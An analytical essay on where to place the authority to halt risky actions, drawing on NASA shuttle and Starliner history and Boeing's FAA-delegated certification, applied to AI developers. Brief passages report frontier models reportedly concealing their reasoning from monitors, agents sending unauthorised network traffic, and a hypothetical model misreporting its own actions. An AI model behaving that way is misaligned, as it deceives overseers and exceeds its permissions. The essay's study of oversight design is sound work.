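# Organisational independence of safety functions: who should hold the power to halt an AI-driven action, and who pays for it

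## What a power to halt is, and what makes it independent

In safety work, organisational independence means separating the people who judge whether a product or operation is safe from the people who have to deliver it. Spaceflight, aviation, nuclear power, medicine and banking have each had to decide where in the organisation to put their safety staff, because the people best placed to see why something shouldn't go ahead often work for the organisation that gains if it does. Companies that build AI systems now face the same decision, as do organisations that use those systems for consequential work. The decision is largely about who has the authority to stop something, and whether that person's job, pay and budget depend on someone who would prefer to go ahead.

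Suppose a company plans to release a new AI model on Monday. On the Thursday before, its testers find that the model sometimes gives a misleading account of what it has done. This may be a quirk of the test, and finding out would take two weeks. The manager whose release would be delayed also pays the testers' salaries from her budget and writes their annual reviews. She could influence their judgment without pressuring them, because they know she has this power and everyone at the company would like the problem to be a quirk of the test.

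The example is invented but plausible. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly questioned whether their companies can safely release their most advanced internal models. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites Axios reporting that some of those models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning from the people who monitor it.

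### Stopping something, and objecting to it

The testers in the example can advise, but they lack a power to halt, which is the authority to prevent or interrupt an action without first persuading the people who want it to go ahead. A right to audit is not a power to halt, because an audit report changes nothing until someone with authority acts on it. A right to publish isn't one either, because although publication can hurt a company badly, it works by changing the minds of the people in charge. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

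The holder is the person or body with the power to halt. The builder is the part of the organisation that must deliver the product or run the operation on time and within budget. The safety function is the people whose job is to find and judge risks in what the builder does, and they are often not the same people as the holder. An override is a decision by someone other than the holder to proceed despite a halt. A holder whom the builder can override at will can only give advice.

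The holder of a power to halt can use it in two ways. The first is to withhold approval, under a rule that nothing happens until the holder says yes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a rule, under which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside customers. The company acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. The second way is to interrupt something already running. If the holder is asleep, short of staff or unsure, an action that needs approval waits, while one that has to be interrupted carries on. An approval rule therefore works better for a weak or overworked holder, but it covers only the actions that count as needing approval, and the builder often has a say in what counts.

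The time available to someone with the power to halt depends on what they are halting. A training run, in which computers adjust a model over weeks or months, leaves the most time. Engineers save copies of the model as they go, so they can pause and resume, losing mostly computing time and schedule. A release can be halted in the days or weeks before its date. Afterwards the company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose files it has let people download. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, can do damage in seconds or minutes, which is too fast for a committee to meet. When an organisation uses an AI output in a decision about a person, such as a loan refusal or a hospital discharge, it sets the time itself. It can hold each decision until someone has looked at the case, or let the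 software's answer take effect at once.

In practice these overlap, since a model in training may be acting as an agent the whole time. The time taken to halt runs from when the damage starts, whether or not anyone has noticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so authority to stop those agents within a second would have been of very little use in June.

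### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The clearest definitions of independence come from software engineering, where checking is called verification and validation. Verification means showing that the software matches its specification, and validation means showing that it does the job its users need. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes a standard for this work, IEEE 1012. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. This section uses the definitions from the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005), which appear in an annex that offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

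Technical independence means that the checkers did not help build the software and that they form their own understanding of the problem it is meant to solve and how it tries to solve it. They use their own test tools, or at least test any they share with the developers, because a fault in a shared tool can hide the same error from both groups. IEEE calls the benefit a "fresh viewpoint".

Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers is responsible for the checking. The checkers choose which parts to examine, how and when to examine them, and which problems to pursue. They send their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing anyone's permission. This kind of independence depends on the reporting line, the chain of superiors who direct and assess someone and can promote or dismiss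 them.

Financial independence means someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, the money for testing can go to fixing whatever is late.

IEEE grades five common arrangements against these definitions.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
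| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, attending the developers' own reviews | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

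Regulations and other standards generally demand the classical form, according to IEEE, where a software failure could cost lives. The US Navy used it for its Trident submarines: one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. (The "embedded evaluators" of the AI industry, outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's access, are not what IEEE means by embedded.)

IEEE's grade for the modified form is hard to accept. The lead contractor does some or all of the building and also manages the checkers, yet IEEE rates the checkers' financial independence as rigorous because they have a separate budget. A committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s was less satisfied with the same arrangement. It pointed out in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* that developers and checkers got both their direction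 and their funding from the same organisation within the lead contractor. A separate budget gives some protection, but whoever sets it can usually change it, so the committee seems to be right under IEEE's own definition, which depends on who controls the money.

None of the three kinds of independence includes a power to halt. IEEE's checkers have a right to deliver findings without obstruction, but the programme's managers decide what to do about those findings. A checker can therefore be independent in all three ways and still be unable to stop anything. Conversely, the release manager in the example could halt the release but has no independence from it.

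### The three lines of defence

Large companies, especially banks, have their own scheme for dividing up these jobs, called the three lines of defence. Operating managers take risks and have to manage them. Risk and compliance staff help, monitor and challenge those managers. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board of directors, so that the board has a source of information other than the executives it oversees. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes the scheme's origins as opaque and dates its popularity to the aftermath of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, has since renamed it the Three Lines Model. The IIA's *Statements of Position* announces a new version, dated July 2026, that primarily addresses boards.

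Schuett divides the roles in an AI company into three lines. The first consists of research leads and product managers, with final responsibility resting with the executive in charge of research or products. The second consists of a risk team under a chief risk officer, plus legal and compliance staff. The third is internal audit, which research laboratories usually lacked in 2022. He advises companies against giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. That advice may make sense given their job descriptions, but it leaves out the kind of people who would have found the fault on Thursday.

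The three lines model is of limited help in deciding who can stop a release. Internal auditors cannot, since Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, summarises their role as assurance and advice without management responsibility or decision-making authority. Schuett counts a legal team in the second line only if it has no decision-making power. The power to halt stays with the operating managers and their superiors, so below the board, the most independent staff have the least authority to stop a release. The board also holds this power and can replace the chief executive, but it meets only occasionally and learns most of what it knows from the people it oversees.

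It is unknown whether the scheme reduces risk. Three quarters of respondents in a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries said their organisations followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. He cites critics who say that second-line staff are too close to the profit-seekers, often lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

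### Two costs, and who feels them

Safety work has two costs, which organisations tend to lump together. The standing cost is the salaries, tools and office space needed to keep the safety function. The halt cost is the money and time lost when somebody stops something. Suppose the testers in the example have a standing cost of $1.5 million a year, and the halt cost of a two-week delay would be $4 million in lost sales.

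Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the fault is real and would cause $1 billion of harm, most of it to customers and shareholders. The delay then costs $4 million and prevents an expected loss of $10 million, so it is well worth having. But the manager stands to lose more personally by delaying. If the date slips, she is certain to lose a $40,000 bonus. If the disaster happens, she loses her job, which she values at $500,000, but at a 1 per cent chance that is an expected loss of only $5,000, so she goes ahead with the release.

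More generally, a halt is worth its cost when the chance of disaster is greater than the halt cost divided by the loss that the halt would prevent. For everyone together the threshold is $4 million over $1 billion, or 0.4 per cent. For the manager it is $40,000 over $500,000, or 8 per cent. At any risk between those two figures she will go ahead when she ought to stop, and she can do it with a perfectly accurate view of the danger. (This assumes that two more weeks of testing would always catch the fault. If they would catch it half the time, both thresholds double and the gap between them stays in proportion.)

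Moving the testers' salaries to a central budget deals only with the standing cost. That helps, because managers do cut checking under pressure. The National Academies committee argued that checking should expand when software changes are large and deadlines critical, but observed that deadlines combined with tight budgets can push managers to check less. The manager still loses her $40,000 if the testers get their delay, though, and she will appeal to whoever can override them.

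Giving the power to someone who is blamed for disasters but bears none of the cost of a halt creates a different problem, because that person's threshold for halting is zero. They would spend $4 million of the company's money to remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the same disaster, an expected loss of $100,000. After a few such halts, the rest of the company would start looking for ways around them.

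### The argument against separation

Many people who build things distrust separate safety departments, and for decent reasons. A separate department lets everyone else stop thinking about safety, and its staff know less about the product than the people they check.

Because of the worry about responsibility, Schuett advises large technology companies to widen the duties of their existing risk team rather than create a new one just for AI. He also quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya on the three lines: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the farther its checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. A slow finding is useless when a release is four days away. IEEE likewise counts familiarity with the system as the main advantage of internal checkers.

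The same Air Force officials, however, said that independent checkers had caught errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that the mere presence of a capable team gave developers an incentive to do better work. This is some evidence against the idea that developers take less care when someone else is checking. The evidence on both sides is thin, because it comes from a presentation about the officials' experience that gave no figures.

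The complaint about knowledge is easier to answer than the complaint about responsibility. Checkers can sit next to the developers and see their work while being paid and directed by someone else, which is IEEE's integrated form. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) similarly says of auditors that "independence does not mean complete isolation". But checkers who spend every day with the builders may come to share their assumptions, which is why IEEE rates the integrated form lower on technical independence. The three lines formally address the complaint about responsibility by leaving the builder responsible for the risk and having others check, but nobody has shown that builders behave accordingly.

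### Five questions

The following questions help determine whether a safety department has an independent power to halt, which its presence on an organisation chart does very little to establish. They apply to reactors and airliners as well as to AI models.

1. Who can halt what? The answer should name a person or body and a particular action, and say whether the holder withholds approval or has to interrupt.
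2. Who appoints the holder, who pays them, and who can dismiss them? These may be three different people, and the one who can dismiss is easy to overlook until somebody uses the power.
3. Who bears the cost of a halt? This means the lost sales and the missed date, as distinct from the safety function's salaries.
4. Can the holder see the problem and act in time? A holder who depends on the builder for information can stop only what the builder reports.
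5. Has anyone used or tested the stop, and who can override it? A power that nobody has ever exercised may still be real, but a test is better evidence than a clause in a charter, and the test that counts most is one in which the builder badly wanted to go ahead.

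## NASA: safety engineers paid by the programmes they checked

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, commonly known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, investigated the disaster. After many hours of testimony, its members realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

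The evening before the launch, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the company that built them. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching in the cold, and their own managers overruled them. No one had thought to invite a safety representative, and the team that made the key decisions during the countdown didn't include one either.

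### Challenger and the silent safety staff

At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle's hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for getting shuttles ready to fly. The Chief Engineer at NASA Headquarters was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. As the flight rate rose after NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, the agency let its safety workforce shrink, apparently because it expected routine flights to need less checking.

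The Rogers Commission believed that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident, and the history of the O-rings is reasonable evidence for that view. In the shuttle's first nine flights, engineers found one O-ring anomaly in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the missions had one. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's reliability director, admitted that his people had the data and had never put it together.

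Independence alone would not have fixed that. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its project offices to report flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Johnson's own director of safety submitted the change, and later said he was trying to streamline the system.

Marshall appeared to have the power to halt launches. On a 1985 flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring in a booster's nozzle to a depth of 0.171 inches, when engineers had expected 0.070 inches at most. NASA responded by placing a launch constraint on the next six flights, which meant that it had formally recognised a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. But the manager of the booster project could waive the constraint at will, and did so flight after flight. Marshall also broke NASA's rules by telling neither the shuttle programme's managers nor Headquarters that the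 constraint existed.

The Commission recommended a new safety office under an associate administrator who would report directly to the Administrator, NASA's head. According to NASA's published response, the Commission wanted this office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff to do the job, and independence from the programmes. NASA created the post and appointed George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta. The head of safety now reported to the Administrator without going through the builders, but most of the safety staff still worked at the field centres and were paid by the programmes.

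### Columbia, and a programme that bought its own safety reviews

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's organisation and history as much weight as the foam.

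The centres' safety offices reviewed the shuttle programme, but by then the programme paid for their shuttle work through task agreements. One safety manager held four posts across a centre, the programme and Headquarters. The Headquarters safety office could write policy, but it had no authority over the programme's safety staff or their budget.

A customer decides which studies to buy and can choose not to commission one that might cause trouble. The safety staff then have to argue at a meeting against engineers who have more data. Money was also short because the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40 per cent in the 1990s, according to Warwick's FlightGlobal report on the Board's findings.

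### The requests for pictures

The day after the launch, analysts reviewing film of it saw the foam strike. Bob Page, who chaired their working group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager at Kennedy, to look into having the military photograph the wing in orbit. NASA had long had formal procedures for such requests but had rarely used them, according to a case study by NASA (2013). Hale, who knew the process and had the necessary clearance, agreed. This was the first of three requests, and the Board also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to an account published by Spaceflight Now.

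Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer, belonged to the team studying the impact. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* recounts that four days into the flight he e-mailed Johnson to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing, and nobody replied. On 21 January he warned colleagues that without better information their analysis could give answers from acceptable to "horrible", and asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003) reports that Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, decided not to seek the pictures, and that Rocha wrote an e-mail giving his opinion of this decision but never sent it.

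Ham said she had never received a formal request for pictures and that the subject had not come up at any of her team's meetings during the flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). Her account differs from the engineers', but much of it is compatible with what they remembered. The engineers asked people who might pass the request on, so it could fail without anyone having to refuse it on the record and give a reason. The Defense Department offered to take pictures, but William Readdy, NASA's head of human spaceflight, did not accept.

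Saving the crew would have required a rescue as well as pictures. NASA analysts later judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage within about a week. Taking the pictures would still have cost very little compared with cancelling a launch. The engineers lacked the power to obtain the evidence they would have needed to make a convincing case for stopping anything.

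### What the Board wanted

To remedy this, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and for every waiver of them (Recommendation 7.5-1). A waiver is permission to fly with something that does not meet a requirement. The shuttle needed many waivers, since any part that did not meet the fail-safe design requirement needed one. A body that grants all waivers can therefore stop a flight by refusing one.

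The authority was also to decide what counted as an anomalous event, run the hazard analyses, and verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters was to fund it directly, and it was to have no connection to schedule or programme cost. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, gave the reason in Warwick's report: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". Under Recommendation 7.5-2, the Headquarters safety office was to have its own resources and direct command of the shuttle programme's whole safety organisation.

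The two recommendations address different failures. The second would stop the programme from buying its own safety reviews. The first would take a set of decisions away from the programme and give them to people who lose nothing when a launch slips. They may halt too readily, as the invented example in the previous section showed. Written requirements limit this problem somewhat, because the authority would be judging whether the shuttle met a known standard, but it would still have a lot of discretion in deciding what is anomalous.

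NASA did not have to carry out either recommendation before flying again. The Board required it to complete 15 of the 29 recommendations first, according to the Return to Flight Task Group (2005). Only one of those 15, recommendation 9.1-1, concerned the independent authority, and it called for a detailed plan to set it up. According to a critique published by SpaceRef, NASA's leaders concentrated on the 15 items and missed the dysfunctional behaviour that both shuttle inquiries had described.

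### What NASA built

The first new body was the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which draws on specialists from across the country. NASA (2004) described it as already providing independent testing, analysis and review, and NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update* reports that it was still doing this for high-risk projects in the 2025 financial year. The Center has its own money and accepts requests from individual employees, so an engineer in Rocha's position can now ask for an analysis that the programme's managers do not want to fund. However, the Center only advises and cannot stop a flight.

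NASA set up its first independent technical authority in 2004 and 2005. The Chief Engineer issued personal warrants to senior specialists, each of whom had the final say over requirements in a particular technical field or system. This was close to what the Board had recommended, but it created a second chain of command that bypassed the centres' own engineering departments. The arrangement was cumbersome and left centre directors with little responsibility for the technical quality of their own staff's work. Around 2006, under a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA dropped the warrants and moved the authority into the centres' engineering organisations.

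The redesign gave up some separation so that the engineers who hold technical authority could work among the people who understand the hardware. NASA pays for their role from institutional funds, outside the programmes' budgets, but their centre director also wants the centre to win and keep programme work. The arrangement therefore falls short of the complete separation from schedule and cost that the Board had wanted.

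NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Under its rules for spaceflight programmes, a decision to accept a leftover risk to human life requires the relevant technical authorities to concur, the people who will run the risk or their representative to consent, and the programme manager to formally accept it.

An employee who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or file a formal dissent. A dissent must have a sound technical reason. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management in both the programme and the technical authority. If they still disagree, they take it up another level, and can continue as far as the Administrator.

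This procedure prevents requests from lapsing without anyone refusing them, because a named person has to answer. Work does not stop automatically during a dispute. A programme manager who thinks it best for the programme may proceed "at risk" while the dispute moves up the hierarchy, provided the next level knows. That is tolerable for a design choice that engineers can reverse later, but much less so for a launch. The person who makes the final decision also answers to the President and Congress for whether NASA flies.

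### Software checkers with a separate budget

NASA has a separate arrangement for checking software. In 1993 it opened a facility for independent verification and validation in Fairmont, West Virginia, now named after the mathematician Katherine Johnson. The Rogers Commission and the National Academies had both pressed for more independent checking. The facility's analysts examine the software of NASA's most critical missions, run their own analysis and tests, and report problems to the project and to the safety organisation.

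Projects at first paid for much of the work of checking their software, but NASA later moved the core funding to the Headquarters safety office, which chooses the missions to check according to their risk. A project manager therefore saves nothing by declining the checks. The manager still decides what to do about most of the findings, and the project spends its own time and money fixing them.

### Starliner

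Starliner is a capsule built by Boeing to take astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA chose Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to develop separate systems, so that one could fly if the other could not. Boeing had a fixed-price contract worth $4.2 billion, and by early 2025 it had absorbed about $2 billion in overruns, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*. Delay therefore cost Boeing money. NASA's programme managers had a different reason to go ahead, since they wanted two working providers. Witnesses described to investigators a belief that the managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

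Starliner's first crewed flight launched on 5 June 2024, carrying Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and engineers had found a helium leak by chance days before launch. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), investigators concluded that NASA had accepted the thruster risk without establishing whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it could not move forward until controllers and the crew restored some of them.

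NASA and Boeing argued for weeks about whether the astronauts could come home in the capsule. The investigators used 66 interviews to examine how the organisations behaved. People described yelling in meetings, and one said that opposing the majority felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Scientific American reported that staff outside Boeing and NASA's crew programme felt particularly excluded. Columbia's engineers had faced a similar burden, because they needed evidence of danger before they could get the pictures that might have provided it.

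This time, NASA brought Starliner back empty, in September 2024. During the descent another thruster failed, this one on the crew module. If its backup had also failed, anyone aboard would have died. Williams and Wilmore returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

It is hard to say how much credit the reforms deserve. NASA passed a real test when it refused to put its astronauts in a spacecraft whose builder wanted to fly them, but it had a second spacecraft available, which made refusing far easier than it would have been in 2003. NASA's wish for two providers had also pushed it towards launching Starliner in the first place. The decision to launch with a known and poorly understood thruster problem reflects less well on the reforms, because NASA's rules gave its technical authorities a say in accepting that risk and the launch went ahead.

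Part of the reason was that NASA didn't have enough data about the spacecraft it was accepting. The investigators attributed this to the agency's early "hands-off approach", which they named as one of three root causes, along with Boeing's inadequate systems engineering and a culture that took greater risks to have two providers. Even an engineer with a protected salary and a route to the Administrator can't object to a test result that the contractor never handed over.

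NASA also failed to declare a mishap while the flight was under way. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, said that a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who should decide about the crew's return. This supports the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's view that an independent body should decide what counts as an anomaly. NASA eventually classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, on 19 February 2026. A week later it replaced the heads of space operations and of the crew programme, although the announcement did not mention Starliner. If managers come to expect to be replaced after a near miss, going ahead becomes a greater personal risk for them, whoever employs the safety staff.

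### Staff and structure in 2025 and 2026

NASA's workforce shrank in 2025, as the agency twice offered employees deferred resignation and let some retire early. NASA acknowledged that its safety panel's annual report lists workforce, budgets and technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports the panel's warning more starkly, saying that staff numbers are heading for their lowest since 1960 and that NASA is losing the technical oversight it needs for its lunar missions. Such losses can weaken a technical authority without changing its formal powers, as happened with the safety offices before Challenger.

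The structure also changed in May 2026, when NASA (2026) announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer. It said this would protect "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". Kshatriya also supervises the centre directors, while the mission directorates, which run the programmes, now report straight to the Administrator, Jared Isaacman. This keeps the chief engineer out of the programmes' chain of command, which reduces the conflict between his two roles. But he now has to help run the agency as well as judge engineering disputes. Some of that work may fall to Christina Koch, an engineer and Artemis II astronaut, who becomes acting deputy chief engineer on 1 November (Dodson, 2026). If neither of them resolves an engineer's dissent, the only remaining appeal is to Isaacman, who is also the programmes' direct superior.

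## Boeing: certifying staff employed by the manufacturer

NASA decides for itself whether its spacecraft are safe to fly. An airliner built in the United States needs approval from an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA doesn't have the staff to examine everything itself, so it lets employees of the manufacturers give many of the approvals on its behalf. More than 1,000 people do this work at Boeing. They represent the government when they sign an approval, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

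### How the FAA delegates its approvals

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, and each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate. An inspector issues the airworthiness certificate after checking that the finished aircraft is safe to operate. This inspection is the last step before delivery, so if the inspector refuses, Boeing cannot deliver the aircraft.

The government has had the power to delegate certification work since the 1920s. The present scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from a 2005 rule, and Boeing joined it in 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, written by an expert panel, explains how it works. A company must first show that it has suitable staff, facilities and experience. It must follow an FAA-approved procedures manual and can perform only the functions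 the FAA has delegated to it. The company then forms a unit from its own employees, known as unit members, who approve engineering designs, witness tests, and inspect parts and aircraft.

While doing this work, a unit member represents the head of the FAA and is legally distinct from the company. The company must give unit members enough authority to do the job and protect them from interference and conflicting duties. An FAA team oversees the unit, and the FAA can take back any function it has delegated.

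Unit members therefore have the power to halt, because they can withhold an approval that Boeing needs. Otherwise, their position resembles IEEE's internal form of checking.

### The case for delegation

The FAA has good reasons for relying on manufacturers' staff. A company's engineers know their design in far more detail than visiting inspectors can, and there are many more of them. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reports that final assembly alone involves more than 2,400 manufacturing processes for the 737 and 4,400 for the 787. FAA inspectors carried out over 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, though the agency's rules required only 54. Even if each audit had covered a different process in final assembly, they would have reached only about one in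 twenty.

Inspectors also tend to work the first shift on weekdays, but Boeing does some jobs, such as pressurising the aircraft, at other times. A senior FAA official told the auditors that newly hired inspectors often have narrow experience and choose to audit what they already know.

In the 2021 to 2023 financial years, the FAA handled nearly 1,100 cases in which Boeing had broken the rules, and Boeing had disclosed about 63 per cent of them itself. That figure somewhat overstates the company's candour, because a manufacturer that promptly reports an inadvertent violation can avoid a civil penalty. Even so, the FAA would probably have missed many of these cases if Boeing had not reported them.

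Delegation is also faster. When unit members did the final inspections, Boeing could present an aircraft whenever it was ready, whereas the FAA makes the company schedule inspections in advance. Inspectors who spend their time checking finished aircraft also can't watch the earlier stages of assembly, where they might catch a defect before the next stage hides it.

In principle the FAA could hire a thousand more people and do the work itself. They would need much the same skills as Boeing's staff, and the expert panel found that the FAA was already losing experienced people who oversaw Boeing's unit.

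### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing fitted it with larger engines and added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The FAA approved the design on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. In both crashes, a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS.

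After an 18-month investigation, Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed excessive delegation, among other things, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They found several cases in which unit members had raised an important safety issue within Boeing but had not told the FAA, because no rule required them to. The concerns went to the unit members' colleagues and managers, and nobody needed to suppress them to keep them from the regulator. Associated Press (2022) recalled revelations that FAA officials knew little about MCAS, a key flight control system implicated in the crashes. The FAA had the authority to refuse MCAS but didn't know enough about it to do so.

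In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX, 39 per cent of unit members told Boeing in an internal survey that they had experienced "undue pressure". The survey doesn't show how strong the pressure was, or whether any member approved something they should have refused, but the result is still remarkable because members have a legal duty to act independently of the company.

By 2015 the FAA was also pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, which found that employees who should have been representing the FAA had been representing the company. Boeing settled. It paid $12 million, risked another $24 million if it broke the terms, and agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA programme would not advocate for the company. The $12 million equalled about five hours of Boeing's 2018 gross profit, which was nearly $20 billion. A penalty of that size does very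 little to offset the cost of delaying a new airliner.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as clear evidence that the regulatory system needed repair. But if the design did comply, an engineer with no ties to Boeing might also have approved it, which limits how much can be blamed on the unit members' divided loyalties. The failure to pass information to the FAA is harder to excuse on those grounds.

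Moving the work into the government wouldn't have removed the pressure, either. The committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of FAA safety staff, drafted in February 2020, 56 per cent of those in the aircraft certification service thought outsiders had too much influence on the agency and that this was affecting safety.

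The order in which regulators grounded the MAX adds to this impression. China acted first, on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash and before anyone had established a cause. Indonesia followed the same day, and Britain and the European Union on 12 March. Canada and then the United States grounded it on 13 March, when the FAA cited new evidence from the crash site and satellite data. The FAA knew the aircraft best, but it waited for evidence linking the crashes and was among the last major regulators to ground it.

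### Moving the unit away from the designers

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which required the FAA to eliminate or minimise manufacturers' interference with unit members. The Act also required companies such as Boeing to run a formal system for managing safety risks, and mandated the expert panel.

In 2019 Boeing's board also put all the company's engineers into a single reporting line under the chief engineer. In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its ODA unit from the design engineers and the business units, and the unit is now part of the office of a new chief aerospace safety officer. In 2022 the company set up an ombudsperson programme to give unit members neutral third-party advice on concerns about their work.

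These changes made the unit more independent of the people running each aircraft programme. However, the chief aerospace safety officer and the designers both reported to the chief engineer, so their reporting lines met one level below the chief executive. The ombudsperson can advise and assist but cannot reverse a bad appraisal.

A unit member who feels pressured can complain, and since September 2022 the FAA has required Boeing to report each allegation. Boeing at first took almost six months on average to report one, but after it updated its procedures in June 2023 it took no more than seven days. When the Office of Inspector General reviewed 34 allegations, the FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average, partly because Boeing kept leaving out details that the FAA needed. Anyone thinking of complaining would have to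 consider what might happen to them at work while the case is open.

### Pay, layoffs and what the expert panel found

The expert panel started work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. Its members, who included specialists from NASA and the FAA, reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. They held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour. They made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA accepted all of them, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

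The panel's methods were mostly qualitative, so its findings can show how retaliation might happen but not how often it does. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

The expert panel thought the 2021 reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. It still saw room for both, particularly in salaries and in the rankings that determine whom Boeing furloughs. Every year Boeing audits how well its engineering unit members perform their work for the FAA, and each engineer's company supervisor, who has authority over their pay and career, takes part. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still answered to the old ones. Some unit members reported that their managers had begun to treat them differently or had given them new assignments they hadn't asked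 for.

Suppose a unit member's refusal delays an aircraft by a week. Without mentioning it to her, her supervisor can put her a few places lower in the furlough ranking, and he may sincerely believe he is judging her teamwork. An investigator would find it very hard to prove retaliation, but her colleagues would conclude that refusing could put their own jobs at risk.

The panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing people outside the unit from the annual audits, and that Boeing create a more autonomous process for investigating safety reports. None of its 53 recommendations would stop Boeing from paying the unit members, although NASA made a similar change when it gave its software checkers a separate budget. Boeing's executives had only a modest financial reason to welcome a refusal. Product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of their annual incentive award for 2022,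 though a 2020 rule lets the board reclaim bonuses from executives whose negligence compromises safety.

The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its reforms to the unit were working. Such evidence could have answered some of these doubts, but the company supplied none.

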